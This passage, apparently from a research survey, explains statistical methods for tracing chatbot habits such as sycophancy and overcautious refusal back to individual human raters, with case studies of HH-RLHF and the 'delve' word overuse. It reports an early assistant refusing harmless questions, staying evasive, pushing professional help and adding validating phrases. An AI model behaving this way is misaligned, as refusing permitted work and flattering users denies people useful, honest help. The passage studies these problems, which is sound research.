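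This is good evidence that some individual habits are stable and become visible only across many labels. But the habits include the length of explanations and the use of words such as "might", and an auditor can infer little from a person's writing style about whether they prefer flattering responses. Style therefore can't replace an estimate of what raters favor, though where raters explain their choices, it could help an auditor check whether two people share one rater ID.

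### A trait or a temporary state

Even a well-estimated coefficient describes only how a rater chose while the labels were being collected. To describe the hypothesized effects of strain discussed earlier, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write a response's score as $r(x,y \mid s)$, where $s$ is the rater's state at the time. If a fraction $q$ of a rater's labels come from a shifted state that raises their chance of choosing validation by $\delta$, their overall rate of choosing it rises by $q\delta$.

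Suppose a rater normally chooses the more validating response half the time, but does so 80% of the time after reading about abuse or self-harm. If 40% of their labels follow such material, their overall rate is 62%. A colleague who reacts the same way but sees none of this material stays at 50%. A random-slopes model would estimate different preferences for the two raters, although each would choose as the other does if they swapped queues.

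An auditor can separate the two explanations by adding the earlier check for drift to the random-slopes model. This means replacing $\beta_i$ with $\beta_i + \delta e_{ik}$, where $e_{ik}$ measures how much distressing material rater $i$ saw shortly before pair $k$, and $\delta$ is now a change in log-odds. A positive $\delta$ would mean that the same raters favor the behavior more after such exposure.

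Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that the preference for unconditional validation grows with cumulative exposure. They would also expect raters' choices to drift within work sessions, and to shift at the same time across raters when their conditions change. The hypothesis becomes less plausible if choices stay stable after accounting for the prompt's topic, the model version and the instructions. They say testing the exposure prediction would require companies' internal data.

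Such data might still not identify the cause, because distressing prompts tend to come in batches. A rater who has just read a prompt about self-harm is likely to be judging another such prompt, where a more validating response may be appropriate. A better test would randomize which queue each rater sees first and then show all raters the same mixed pairs.

### Labels without a settled preference

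Some raters may also have no stable preference to find. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for PRISM raters who had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. One person gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps seeing it as balanced one time and evasive the next.

The researchers classified 44 such cases with differences of at least 15 points. They judged that 57% reflected no real preference and that 32% reflected a preference made up on the spot. These shares apply only to cases that were already inconsistent. Of the 683 pairs of similar items that the same person rated, 20% differed by 15 points or more. Scores can also change while choices stay the same, because a rater who is stricter one day may lower both responses' scores equally.

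Ghafouri and colleagues argue that modeling a separate noise level for each rater is not enough to handle inconsistent answers, because an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on how the question is worded. They also found that in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, so an auditor who ignored consistency could mistake careless raters for permissive ones.

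There is little direct evidence on how often people repeat their choices between responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so 74% of the time when they had originally called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If there were no ties, someone who chooses their favorite in each pair 80% of the time would be expected to make the same choice twice 68% of the time. With only ten people and 75 comparisons, the estimate is rough.

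People seem more consistent when they judge something more concrete. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators used a five-point scale to rate how similar two responses were. When they saw the same pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed, every new rating was within one point of the original. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard, since a one-point change on a preference scale can turn a slight preference into a tie.

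Having raters label the same pairs twice would show how consistent their choices are, which their overall rates can't. Two raters could both choose flattery in 60% of mixed pairs. One might have a firm preference that depends on the topic, always choosing flattery for creative work and never for factual questions, and would repeat every choice. The other might have a weak general leaning, with a 60% chance of choosing flattery in any pair, and would repeat only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of their choices.

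An auditor who repeats a pair to check a rater's consistency should hide the rater's earlier choice, reverse the order of the responses and leave enough time for the rater to forget them. Repeating some pairs within a session and others weeks later would help distinguish random answering from slower changes in taste or working conditions. Repeats can't show whether a consistent rater understood the task as intended, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "supportive" will keep giving the same answers.

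Tracing a behavior to a rater also doesn't require the rater to repeat every choice. The weak but general leaning in the example could still matter if it persists across thousands of labels. To check for persistence, an auditor can estimate each rater's tendency from one month's pairs and again from different pairs a month later, then correlate the two sets of estimates. With 40 mixed pairs per month and a $\tau$ of 0.3, the expected correlation would be only about 0.47 even if nobody's taste had changed.

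## Finding groups of raters with latent-class models

A latent-class model assumes that the pool contains a few groups of raters with different preferences, whereas a random-slopes model places all raters on one bell curve. An auditor can use a latent-class model to estimate each group's size and preferences, and how likely each rater is to belong to each group. The groups are inferred from the labels alone, so they may not match groups based on raters' declared age or nationality.

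### Raters who make errors

Latent-class methods for raters go back to Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They studied measurement errors in patient records and showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the right answer.

In their model, each item has a true label that nobody observes. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table whose entry $\pi^{(i)}_{\ell k}$ is the probability that rater $i$ answers $k$ when the truth is $\ell$. An auditor who knew the true labels could fill in these tables by counting. An auditor who knew the tables could infer the true labels, by giving more weight to reliable raters. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm begins without either and alternates between the two:

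1. Guess each item's true label. The usual starting point is the majority vote, according to *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016).
2. Estimate how common each true label is, and fill in each rater's confusion matrix by counting, as if the guesses were right. This is the M-step (maximization).
3. Use these estimates and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true label for every item. This is the E-step (expectation).
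4. Go back to step 2, now counting each item fractionally according to these probabilities. Stop when the estimates barely change.

No round lowers the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed labels under the model. Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure".

For example, suppose three raters judge whether a response contains a factual error, and half of all responses do. Two raters, who are each right 60% of the time, see an error. The third, who is right 90% of the time, does not. These answers have a probability of $0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.036$ if there is an error and $0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.144$ if there isn't. The chance of an error is therefore only 20%, even though two of the three raters saw one.

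*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) constructs a case in which most raters are spammers. In this case, majority voting fails no matter how much data one collects, while the Dawid-Skene estimate quickly approaches the truth. The paper also shows that majority voting is more robust when the Dawid-Skene model's assumptions are wrong.

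The Dawid-Skene model assumes that each item has one true label, which may well be wrong for preferences. Suppose 70% of raters reliably choose the blunt response and 30% reliably choose the flattering one. The model would treat the blunt response as the truth and the 30% as wrong nearly every time. Each of their votes for the flattering response would then raise the estimated probability that the blunt response was correct.

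### A separate reward model for each class

A mixture of Bradley-Terry models has no true labels. The hidden variable belongs to the rater instead of the item: each rater is in one of $K$ classes, and each class has its own reward $r_k$. Let $\rho_k$ be the share of raters in class $k$. Let $\Delta_{k,ij}$ be the score that $r_k$ gives to the response rater $i$ chose in their $j$-th pair, minus the score it gives to the other response. With $n$ raters and $m_i$ labels from rater $i$, the likelihood is

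$$L = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_k \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} \sigma(\Delta_{k,ij})$$

The product inside the sum is the probability of all of rater $i$'s choices if that rater belongs to class $k$. The sum averages over the classes because the rater's class is unknown. Rater IDs are essential because the model assumes that a rater stays in the same class for all of their labels.

The E-step calculates the probability that rater $i$ belongs to class $k$:

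$$h_{ik} = \frac{\rho_k \prod_{j} \sigma(\Delta_{k,ij})}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \rho_l \prod_{j} \sigma(\Delta_{l,ij})}$$

The M-step updates the class shares and the reward models:

$$\rho_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_{ik}, \qquad r_k = \arg\max_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_{ik} \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} \log \sigma(\Delta_{ij})$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the same score difference under a candidate reward $r$. This is ordinary reward-model training, except that a rater's labels count more in the classes to which the rater probably belongs.

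*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) applies these steps to DPO's implicit reward, which gives a tuned policy for each class. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler version with hard assignment, which puts each rater entirely in the class that best explains their choices.

### An illustration with two classes

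Suppose 30% of raters belong to class A and choose the agreeing response in 80% of mixed pairs. The other 70% belong to class B and choose it in 40%. One rater chose the agreeing response in 7 of 10 mixed pairs.

Those choices have a probability of $0.8^7 \times 0.2^3 = 0.00168$ under class A and $0.4^7 \times 0.6^3 = 0.00035$ under class B. Multiplying by the class shares gives 0.00050 and 0.00025, so the rater has about a 0.67 probability of belonging to class A. In the next M-step, each of the rater's labels counts toward class A with weight 0.67 and toward class B with weight 0.33.

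Each agreeing choice doubles the odds that a rater belongs to class A (0.8 versus 0.4), and each correcting choice divides them by three (0.2 versus 0.6). A rater who agreed at the same 70% rate over 40 pairs would have a more than 99% probability of belonging to A. Hard assignment would put both raters in class A and lose the difference in certainty.

The table shows how well an auditor who already knows the class shares and rates could sort this pool by flagging every rater more likely to belong to class A than to class B.

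| Mixed pairs per rater | Class A raters flagged | Flagged raters who belong to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – |
| 6 | 66% | 13% |
| 10 | 88% | 13% |
| 40 | Over 99% | Under 1% |

By the earlier estimate, the median rater in Community Alignment has about six useful pairs. Even though the two classes are very different, an auditor with six pairs per rater would miss about a third of class A, and about one in eight of the raters flagged would not belong to that class.

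### How many labels each rater has to give

In practice the auditor also has to estimate the class shares and rates, which is impossible in the example with only one label per rater. Raters choose agreement $0.3 \times 80 + 0.7 \times 40 = 52\%$ of the time overall, exactly as they would if every rater had a 52% chance of choosing it. Adding more raters would make the 52% estimate more precise but would not help the auditor estimate the class shares or rates.

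With two labels per rater, 30.4% of raters would choose agreement both times, compared with 27.0% in a uniform pool. This difference shows that raters vary, but it doesn't identify the classes. A pool split evenly between raters who choose agreement 70% of the time and raters who choose it 34% of the time would produce the same figures. Three labels per rater are enough in principle to distinguish this pool from the original, but 31.7% of raters would choose agreement exactly twice in the original pool and 33.3% in the evenly split one, a difference so small that detecting it would take about 2,000 raters. If all mixed pairs are alike, identifying $K$ classes requires at least $2K-1$ labels per rater, or nine for five classes.

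Varied pairs don't solve the problem if each rater gives only one label. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this with a pool in which half the raters have one set of preferences and the other half have exactly the opposite. Every comparison then splits 50–50, whatever the preferences are. They show that letting each rater choose among three responses can solve the problem, provided the responses vary enough and the ones shown to a rater don't depend on that rater's preferences.

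A third option helps distinguish divided raters from indifferent ones. Suppose half the raters score a flattering response at 2, a neutral one at 0 and a blunt one at −2, and the other half reverse these scores. Votes between any two of the responses split evenly, as they would if all raters were indifferent. When raters choose among all three, the neutral response wins only 12% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all raters were indifferent.

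The researchers tested this with simulated raters who each made a single choice. Two groups had opposite personalities, and a third group differed from both. After training on choices between two responses, the tuned models ranked responses correctly 52% and 55% of the time for the two opposite groups. After training on choices among three responses, they did so 58% of the time for both groups. Models trained with the true group labels reached 76% and 77%. Adding a third option therefore improved accuracy, but with only one choice per rater, most of the gap to the models trained with true labels remained.

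Chidambaram and colleagues also show that enough varied two-way choices can reveal an individual rater's preferences, but the number needed grows with the number of features in the reward. A reward with thousands of features would require thousands of comparisons from every rater. An auditor who codes one behavior in advance has far less to estimate, which is a good reason to fit the classes to coded mixed pairs rather than to every difference between responses.

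Having raters label the same pair more than once shows whether they have lasting differences at all. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) point out in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that a 50–50 split has at least three explanations. Every rater may be choosing inconsistently, half may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or nobody may have a preference but the interface forces them to choose. Repeat labels from the same rater reveal lasting disagreement, and letting raters abstain reveals when they have no preference.

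They prove that lasting differences between raters can be measured by comparing how often different raters disagree on a pair with how often a rater disagrees with their own earlier choice. The gap between these two rates equals half the variance in raters' underlying preferences, on a scale from −1 to +1. In the example with classes A and B, different raters disagree 49.9% of the time and a rater disagrees with themselves 43.2% of the time, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points. If all raters had the same underlying preferences, the gap would be zero. The result assumes that repeated answers are independent, so raters who remember their earlier choices would make the gap too large. A gap also doesn't show that raters form distinct groups, since gradual differences between individuals would produce one too.

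Linking labels from the same rater helps even if nobody recovers the groups. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses pairs of linked labels to improve DPO when the goal is to serve the average preference. According to the paper, EM lacks guarantees, and identifying types of raters takes further assumptions. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues show that response times can make the average preference identifiable when raters are anonymous, but an auditor can't tell from an average which raters favored flattery.

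### Experiments with simulated raters

EM can find groups when they are large, distinct and known to exist. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 60 raters, half with one set of preferences and half with another. The researchers fitted two reward models with hard assignment, and by the fourth round the algorithm had sorted all 60 raters correctly on each of three datasets.

The same study found that pooling raters makes a reward model less accurate for a minority group. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted each group's choices about 70% of the time. When one group was twice as large as the other, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49%, and when it was ten times as large, accuracy was 42%. A developer who looks only at the pooled model could easily mistake the smaller group's choices for noise.

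Chidambaram and colleagues used a harder test, with 1,500 simulated raters who answered according to opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each rater answered 32 questions. Compared with pooled DPO, EM improved accuracy for Britain (71% versus 68%) and Pakistan (77% versus 75%) but lowered it slightly for Indonesia and Mexico. It produced larger reward gaps in the right direction for all four countries. The researchers scored each country on whichever of the resulting models suited it best, so these figures don't directly show whether EM grouped the raters correctly.

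Other methods avoid fixed classes. Variational preference learning (Poddar et al., 2024) uses a neural network to infer a point in a continuous space of preferences from a few of a person's labels, and the reward model takes that point as an input. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also describes a way to infer a new person's reward from a few examples. These methods may suit personalization better, but an auditor would still have to work out how a position in such a space relates to flattery.

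### The Sign Estimator comparison

More classes can make the results worse. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) compared EM with pooling and with their own method, using 200 simulated people based on interviews with real ones. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer either response in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers then drew 4,000 raters from the 200 profiles and sampled five labels from each rater.

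The aim was to recover the population's average preference. Pooling disagreed with that average on about 12% of pairs. EM with two classes did better than pooling, but it got worse with three and five classes. The Sign Estimator did best, with about 8% disagreement. It trains the reward model to match the direction of each choice but not how lopsided the choices are, and it doesn't use rater IDs.

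Aouad and colleagues suggest two reasons for the deterioration: splitting the raters leaves less data per class, and EM may settle on a spurious solution. The first is plausible, because each reward had 2,880 coefficients and five equal classes would have only 4,000 labels each. Another, simpler reason may be how the classes were averaged. The paper's text weights each class by its number of raters, but its pseudocode weights all classes equally. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, tiny classes would have counted too much, and this would probably matter more with five classes than with two.

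The simulated people also had 200 individual sets of preferences, so there was no correct number of classes to find. The differences were fairly mild, and two people's chances of preferring a given response differed by 10 percentage points on average. If two equally common classes chose agreement 55% and 45% of the time, even a rater who chose it five times out of five would have only a 73% chance of belonging to the first class.

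The version of *The Sign Estimator* presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning added tests on real human feedback. In those tests too, the sign estimator predicted preferences more accurately than several methods that model groups of users. A developer who only wants a good average reward may therefore have little reason to infer groups. The sign estimator can't replace those methods for tracing, because it estimates nothing about individual raters. The comparison also doesn't show how often EM put a rater in the wrong class.

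### Checking that the classes are real

Adding a class never lowers the best achievable likelihood, so an auditor can't choose the number of classes by fit alone. Even two classes may be too many if raters' preferences vary continuously. Suppose their preferences for agreement follow a bell curve, with a mean of 52% and a spread ($\tau$) of 0.3 in log-odds. A two-class model would roughly describe this pool as half "agreers", who choose agreement 59% of the time, and half "correctors", who choose it 45% of the time, although most raters are in between. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a continuous spectrum.

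To check this, the auditor can hold out some labels from every rater, fit models to the rest, and compare how well they predict the held-out labels. The comparison should include the random-slopes model and latent-class models with different numbers of classes. If the latent-class models predict no better than the random-slopes model, the auditor has no basis in the data for claiming that the raters form groups.

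EM can also stop at a poor solution because each round only improves on the last one. If all classes start with the same reward model, the E-step assigns every rater the same probabilities and the classes never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues start from a grouping made by K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, but warn that the result is sensitive to the starting point. An auditor should run EM from many random starts and compare the best solutions. If two solutions have nearly the same likelihood but put different people in the flattery-loving class, neither is a sound basis for naming anyone. The auditor can also refit the model to random halves of each rater's labels and check that the rater's class stays the same.

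Some classes may reflect differences in the prompts raters saw more than differences in their preferences. The mixture models above assume that prompts are unrelated to a rater's class, but this assumption fails when raters write or choose their own prompts. In the earlier example of poems and factual questions, a latent-class model without topic effects would sort the raters into two groups even though their tastes are identical. The auditor should include topic effects in the model, then assign raters to classes using only their choices on creative prompts and check whether those classes also have different preferences on factual prompts.

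Careless raters may also form a class, and they can appear to favor flattery in a pool that usually rejects it. One remedy is to add a class whose raters choose each response in a pair with 50% probability. This resembles the two-type version of Cai and Li's model, which has careless and attentive users. Cai and Li prove that EM finds the right answer in their model with enough data, if all users have the same known average preference for the stronger model when attentive. An auditor looking for a group that favors flattery can't assume a shared preference, so they need at least two attentive classes alongside the careless one.

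The model also needs pairs in which one response is clearly bad, like those in the earlier attention check. Suppose attentive raters reject the bad response 95% of the time. If a rater rejects it in 9 of 10 such pairs, those choices are about 32 times as likely from an attentive rater as from one choosing at random.

Even a stable class of attentive raters may be wrongly labeled "sycophantic". Classes fitted to all pairs tend to reflect whatever divides raters most. In Community Alignment, that was whether they preferred paragraphs or lists, so a two-class model might well separate raters by formatting preference. If the raters who preferred paragraphs also chose flattery slightly more often, an auditor who examined the classes afterwards could mistake a difference in formatting preference for one in sycophancy.

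The auditor should therefore define sycophancy before fitting the model, then fix each rater's class and collect new labels on pairs that distinguish the possible explanations. For example, raters could choose between a warm response that corrects a false belief and a cold one that endorses it. If the supposedly sycophantic class mostly chooses the warm correction, its members probably value warmth more than agreement.

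## Telling error from viewpoint and from instructions

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. One response names the combinations and explains why to avoid them. The other refuses because the information could help someone make a toxic gas. Most raters choose the first response, but one rater chooses the refusal in this pair and in most pairs like it.

A rater who chose the safer response may have misread the question, may think the risk of misuse outweighs the benefit, or may be following a rule to prefer safer responses. The labels would look the same in all three cases, but the developer should respond differently to each. An error is a choice the rater would change after a careful second look, and the developer can correct or discard it. A viewpoint is a choice the rater would keep, so the developer has to decide how much weight to give it. An instruction effect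 lasts only as long as the rule does, and the developer can fix it by rewriting the rule.

### Disagreement as noise

Much of machine learning treats disagreement between raters as noise around a correct answer. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) describes two common ways to resolve disagreement: combining the labels into one, and dropping the items people disagree on. Plank accepts that a single correct answer makes sense where people largely agree, such as on whether an image contains a bird.

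Preference labels contain plain errors too. In its instructions for the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic warned crowdworkers that the model often invents websites and told them to treat any link with great suspicion. Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers still often preferred responses with links that didn't work. This is hard to see as a viewpoint, since a rater who had clicked the link would probably have chosen differently.

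The best argument for pooling is that random errors tend to cancel out. In a sample of about 320 pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. The largest preference model was trained only on crowdworkers' labels, but its choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the crowdworkers' choices did. If the disagreement had come only from a taste that all the crowdworkers shared, the model should have learned that taste and matched the researchers no more often than the crowdworkers did. Pooling seems to have averaged out some individual deviations, although the difference was small for a sample of this size. Some of those deviations may have been minority views, which pooling averages out just as effectively as errors.

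Agreement with others is also a poor measure of who makes errors. Bai and colleagues tried having crowdworkers review each other's conversations, and found that people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. A filter based on those scores would have penalized them for choosing harder topics.

### Disagreement as information

Plank uses the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, because "disagreement" suggests that two views can't both be right. On questions such as whether a comment is toxic, several answers may be reasonable. Plank also cites evidence that training only on items with high agreement among annotators can produce worse models.

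*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that majority votes can make consistent raters look inconsistent. Suppose 30% of raters always prefer a refusal to the question about cleaners, and the rest never do. If three randomly chosen raters judge each of many similar pairs, the cautious raters will form the majority on about 22% of them, so the majority labels will contradict each other even though no rater made a mistake.

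Their alternative is a model with shared layers and a separate output for each annotator. They tested it on 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labeled for hate speech, and on Reddit posts that 82 people had labeled for emotions. On seven yes-or-no tasks, the model did at least as well as one trained on majority labels. The spread of its outputs also matched disagreement among annotators better than conventional measures of uncertainty did.

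The researchers scored both models on how well they predicted the majority label. The result therefore shows that keeping individual labels need not reduce accuracy, but it can't show that the dissenting labels had merit. Plank criticizes this practice across the field, where most papers on learning from label variation still test their methods against a single correct answer.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, has a similar aim. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe it as a way to retain dissenting perspectives instead of collapsing them into a majority label. For the cautious rater, this would mean predicting what people like them prefer and then choosing how much weight to give it, instead of letting majority voting set that weight by default. A developer might give the cautious view more weight in an app for children than in one for chemists.

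However, a careless rater would also look like a dissenter, and Plank lists separating errors from real variation as an open problem. Low agreement alone can't show whether raters made mistakes or held different views. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives a chance-corrected agreement of 27% for the same emotion dataset and 46% for a hate speech dataset. In a yes-or-no task where both answers are equally common, 27% means two raters give the same answer about 64% of the time. This could happen if everyone had the same view but made mistakes 24% of the time, or if nobody made mistakes and 24% of raters took the minority side on each item. The repeat labels described earlier would tell the two cases apart.

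### Background and the individual rater

Annotators' backgrounds affect some kinds of labels, as in three studies cited by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues. In Waseem (2016), feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowdworkers about hate speech. In Luo and colleagues (2020), annotators' political affiliation affected how they judged the neutrality of political stances. In Patton and colleagues (2019), people from communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their own experience and labeled aggression differently from graduate students. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues warn that such annotators would be rare on general crowdwork platforms, so a majority vote would usually go against them.

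In these studies, people labeled single texts, so the results don't show how much raters' backgrounds affect their choices between two chatbot responses. Background seems likely to affect safety judgments, because people's experiences influence which risks they think of. DICES is well suited to testing this because it has many raters per conversation.

An auditor could learn little about any one person from a difference between groups, even a real one. Suppose two equally large groups of raters differ by 0.3 in log-odds in their average preference for caution, and individuals within each group vary with a standard deviation of 0.6. Group membership then explains only about 6% of the variation. If an auditor picked one person at random from each group, the person from the more cautious group would be more cautious 64% of the time. Among the most cautious tenth of all raters, about 29% would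 belong to the less cautious group.

Small workforces make group comparisons harder still. Bai and colleagues surveyed 28 of the crowdworkers who regularly received their high-priority tasks. None was 55 or older, and a comparison of Black and white raters would set one person against nineteen. The survey was also anonymous, so nobody can match the answers to the raters' labels.

Background is also a poor guide to carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether demographic, ideological, psychological or behavioral traits predicted which people gave inconsistent harm ratings. The traits explained little or none of the variation, although the study could not rule out small effects. This result gives an auditor no support for assuming that an unusual group is simply less careful.

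### Raters who did what they were told

Instructions can influence people in unintended ways. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 language-understanding datasets that crowdworkers had written after reading instructions with a few examples. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one pattern of wording, and about 61% of the collected items had the same pattern. In Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, about 36% of the examples and about 59% of the questions crowdworkers wrote had the form "What is the name...".

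A common pattern might reflect the task rather than the examples people saw. Parmar and colleagues checked this for two datasets by comparing questions that people wrote with and without seeing examples. The pattern was much less common without examples, which is good evidence that the examples caused much of it. The effect on preference labels could be smaller, because choosing between two responses leaves less room for imitation than writing questions does. But a rater who sees several examples of good refusals could still infer that refusing is generally safer.

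Raters can also read the same instruction differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each rater may still be consistent, so the paper recommends interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether particular items work differently for different groups. If the cautious rater takes "harmless" to mean that a response contains no dangerous information at all, a clearer definition might be enough to change their choices.

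### How Anthropic's early assistant became evasive

HH-RLHF is the best-documented case of labeling that led to overcautious refusals. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, but the design of the red-teaming task limited what their choices could teach the model. Workers picked the more harmful of two responses, and training treated the other as better, so a flat refusal ranked above a response that helped with a harmful request.

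Each conversation continued from the more harmful response, so the model never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like after the first turn. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. A flat refusal is much easier to learn, because the model only has to recognize that a request is harmful.

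The caution spread well beyond harmful requests. At one stage, many of the tuned models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. *Constitutional AI* adds that the assistant often refused to answer controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable message. These behaviors could have arisen even if no rater preferred refusals of harmless requests, since the model may have generalized too broadly from harmful ones.

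The instructions may have contributed more directly to the advice about professional help. A guide for the helpfulness task said that, on important or sensitive questions, the AI should be especially humble and encourage the user to seek expert advice. Bai and colleagues instead attribute the problem to tuning that put too much emphasis on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. They partly solved it by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during tuning. Since this required no relabeling, the raters' choices can't have been the only cause.

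*Constitutional AI* gives two explanations for the evasiveness. The first, mentioned earlier, is that the crowdworkers were responsible. The second is that the researchers had simply asked for the more harmless response, which probably produced a lot of data favoring evasiveness. According to a footnote, asking for the more *harmful* response may also have been a cause. The second explanation is fairer to the crowdworkers, because a flat refusal often is the more harmless response. An auditor would need dated copies of the instructions to determine which instruction applied to which label.

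Those copies should include informal messages. The researchers gave about 30 selected crowdworkers regular guidance on Slack and discussed difficult cases with them there. One message suggested treating factual inaccuracy as a form of harm. A latent-class model might separate these crowdworkers from the rest of the pool, and an auditor who hadn't seen the messages could mistake the effect of the guidance for a difference in values.

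The assistant trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was still more harmless than a helpful-only assistant under the later rule to prefer less evasive responses, but by a much smaller margin than in the earlier paper. Its harmlessness score also fell late in tuning, and the researchers suspect it was becoming more evasive.

This is consistent with the earlier labels reflecting the earlier instructions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions. Anthropic had also switched from crowdworkers on MTurk and Upwork to Surge AI, and its models had improved. The new rule applied only to comparisons used to evaluate the models, so the assistant had still learned from labels collected under the old instructions.

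The paper's main method replaced human harmlessness labels with labels from an AI model that followed written principles. The resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive", which suggests that the human labels had contributed to evasiveness, although other parts of the training changed too. When the researchers trained this assistant for too long, it began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies to most red-teaming prompts. If the harmlessness labels had come from people, an auditor might well have blamed these phrases on raters who liked emotional validation.

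### The "delve" case

The best-known public attempt to trace a chatbot's habit to a group of raters concerns the word "delve", which ChatGPT used far more often than people did. In April 2024, *The Guardian* published Alex Hern's newsletter "How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) cites it for the hypothesis that chatbots favor words like "delve" because those words are more common in the English of the people who rate responses, such as Nigerian English.

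This would be true only if the words were more common in those varieties of English, raters who speak those varieties preferred responses containing the words more than other raters do, and their labels had changed the model. Juzek and Ward tested some of these conditions.

They started with 21 words that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020 and that ChatGPT overused. In the International Corpus of English, which covers many national varieties, these words did not appear to be especially common in any one variety. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because most of the national collections have about a million words each. Chance could easily explain why a word appeared five times in one collection and ten times in another.

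Next, 201 people in India chose between abstracts with and without the overused words. They slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not statistically significant. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they significantly preferred the other abstract. Juzek and Ward suspect some participants already associated "delve" with AI. They also think forcing ChatGPT to use particular words may have made those abstracts worse.

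In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) ran a larger follow-up with a different set of words. They compared text from Meta's Llama 3.2 before and after tuning, and looked for words that the tuned version used much more. The verb "underscore", for example, rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words. They recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to choose between abstracts of similar length that contained many or few of these words.

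After excluding 187 people, mostly for failing attention checks, Juzek and Ward found that participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. They describe this preference as highly significant, but the test behind that claim treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. Their second analysis, which allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, gives the same estimate with a 95% interval of about 49% to 56%, which includes 50%, or no preference. The very large test statistic they report for this analysis compares 52.4% with zero instead of with 50%. Participants also tended to reject abstracts containing "nuanced", the word whose use had increased most. The evidence that these raters liked the overused words is therefore weak.

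A preference this small would also be unlikely to explain the change in the model. In the simple tuning theory from earlier, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.10, which would make the favored wording about 2.6 times as common at a tilt strength of 10. The 29-fold increase in "underscore" would need a tilt strength of about 35. The raters behind Llama may have had stronger preferences than these participants, or another part of its tuning may have caused the increase.

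The follow-up could not test the claim about Africa, because all the participants came from the Global South and there was nobody to compare them with. It could not test "delve" either, because Juzek and Ward removed every abstract that contained the word. They leave open whether raters' age, location, dialect or task explains the preference. They suggest, for example, that people who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality, which could happen in any country.

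The claim that African raters taught ChatGPT to say "delve" has not yet been proved. A direct test would give the same abstracts to raters from several regions under the same working conditions. If the true difference between two regions were only 2.4 percentage points, researchers would need at least 6,800 ratings from each to have a good chance of detecting it. Even if they found a clear difference, they would still need company records to learn who rated the responses that ChatGPT learned from, and they would need retraining to learn whether the model would use "delve" less without those raters' labels.

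### Four checks on a rater who stands out

An auditor can test the rater who prefers refusals rather than guess from a nationality or job title. The simplest check is to show the rater some of the same pairs again. Rewording some of the prompts also helps, because people can react to wording more than they realize. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed, the same person's scores for two equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. One person scored two requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

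Repeat labels can't separate a rater's viewpoint from the effect of instructions, because both produce consistent choices. To tell them apart, the auditor has to change the instructions. The rater could judge 50 comparable pairs under the old rules and 50 under rules that call for full answers to harmless questions. If they chose the refusal in 60% of pairs under the old rules and 20% under the new ones, the drop would be 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points.

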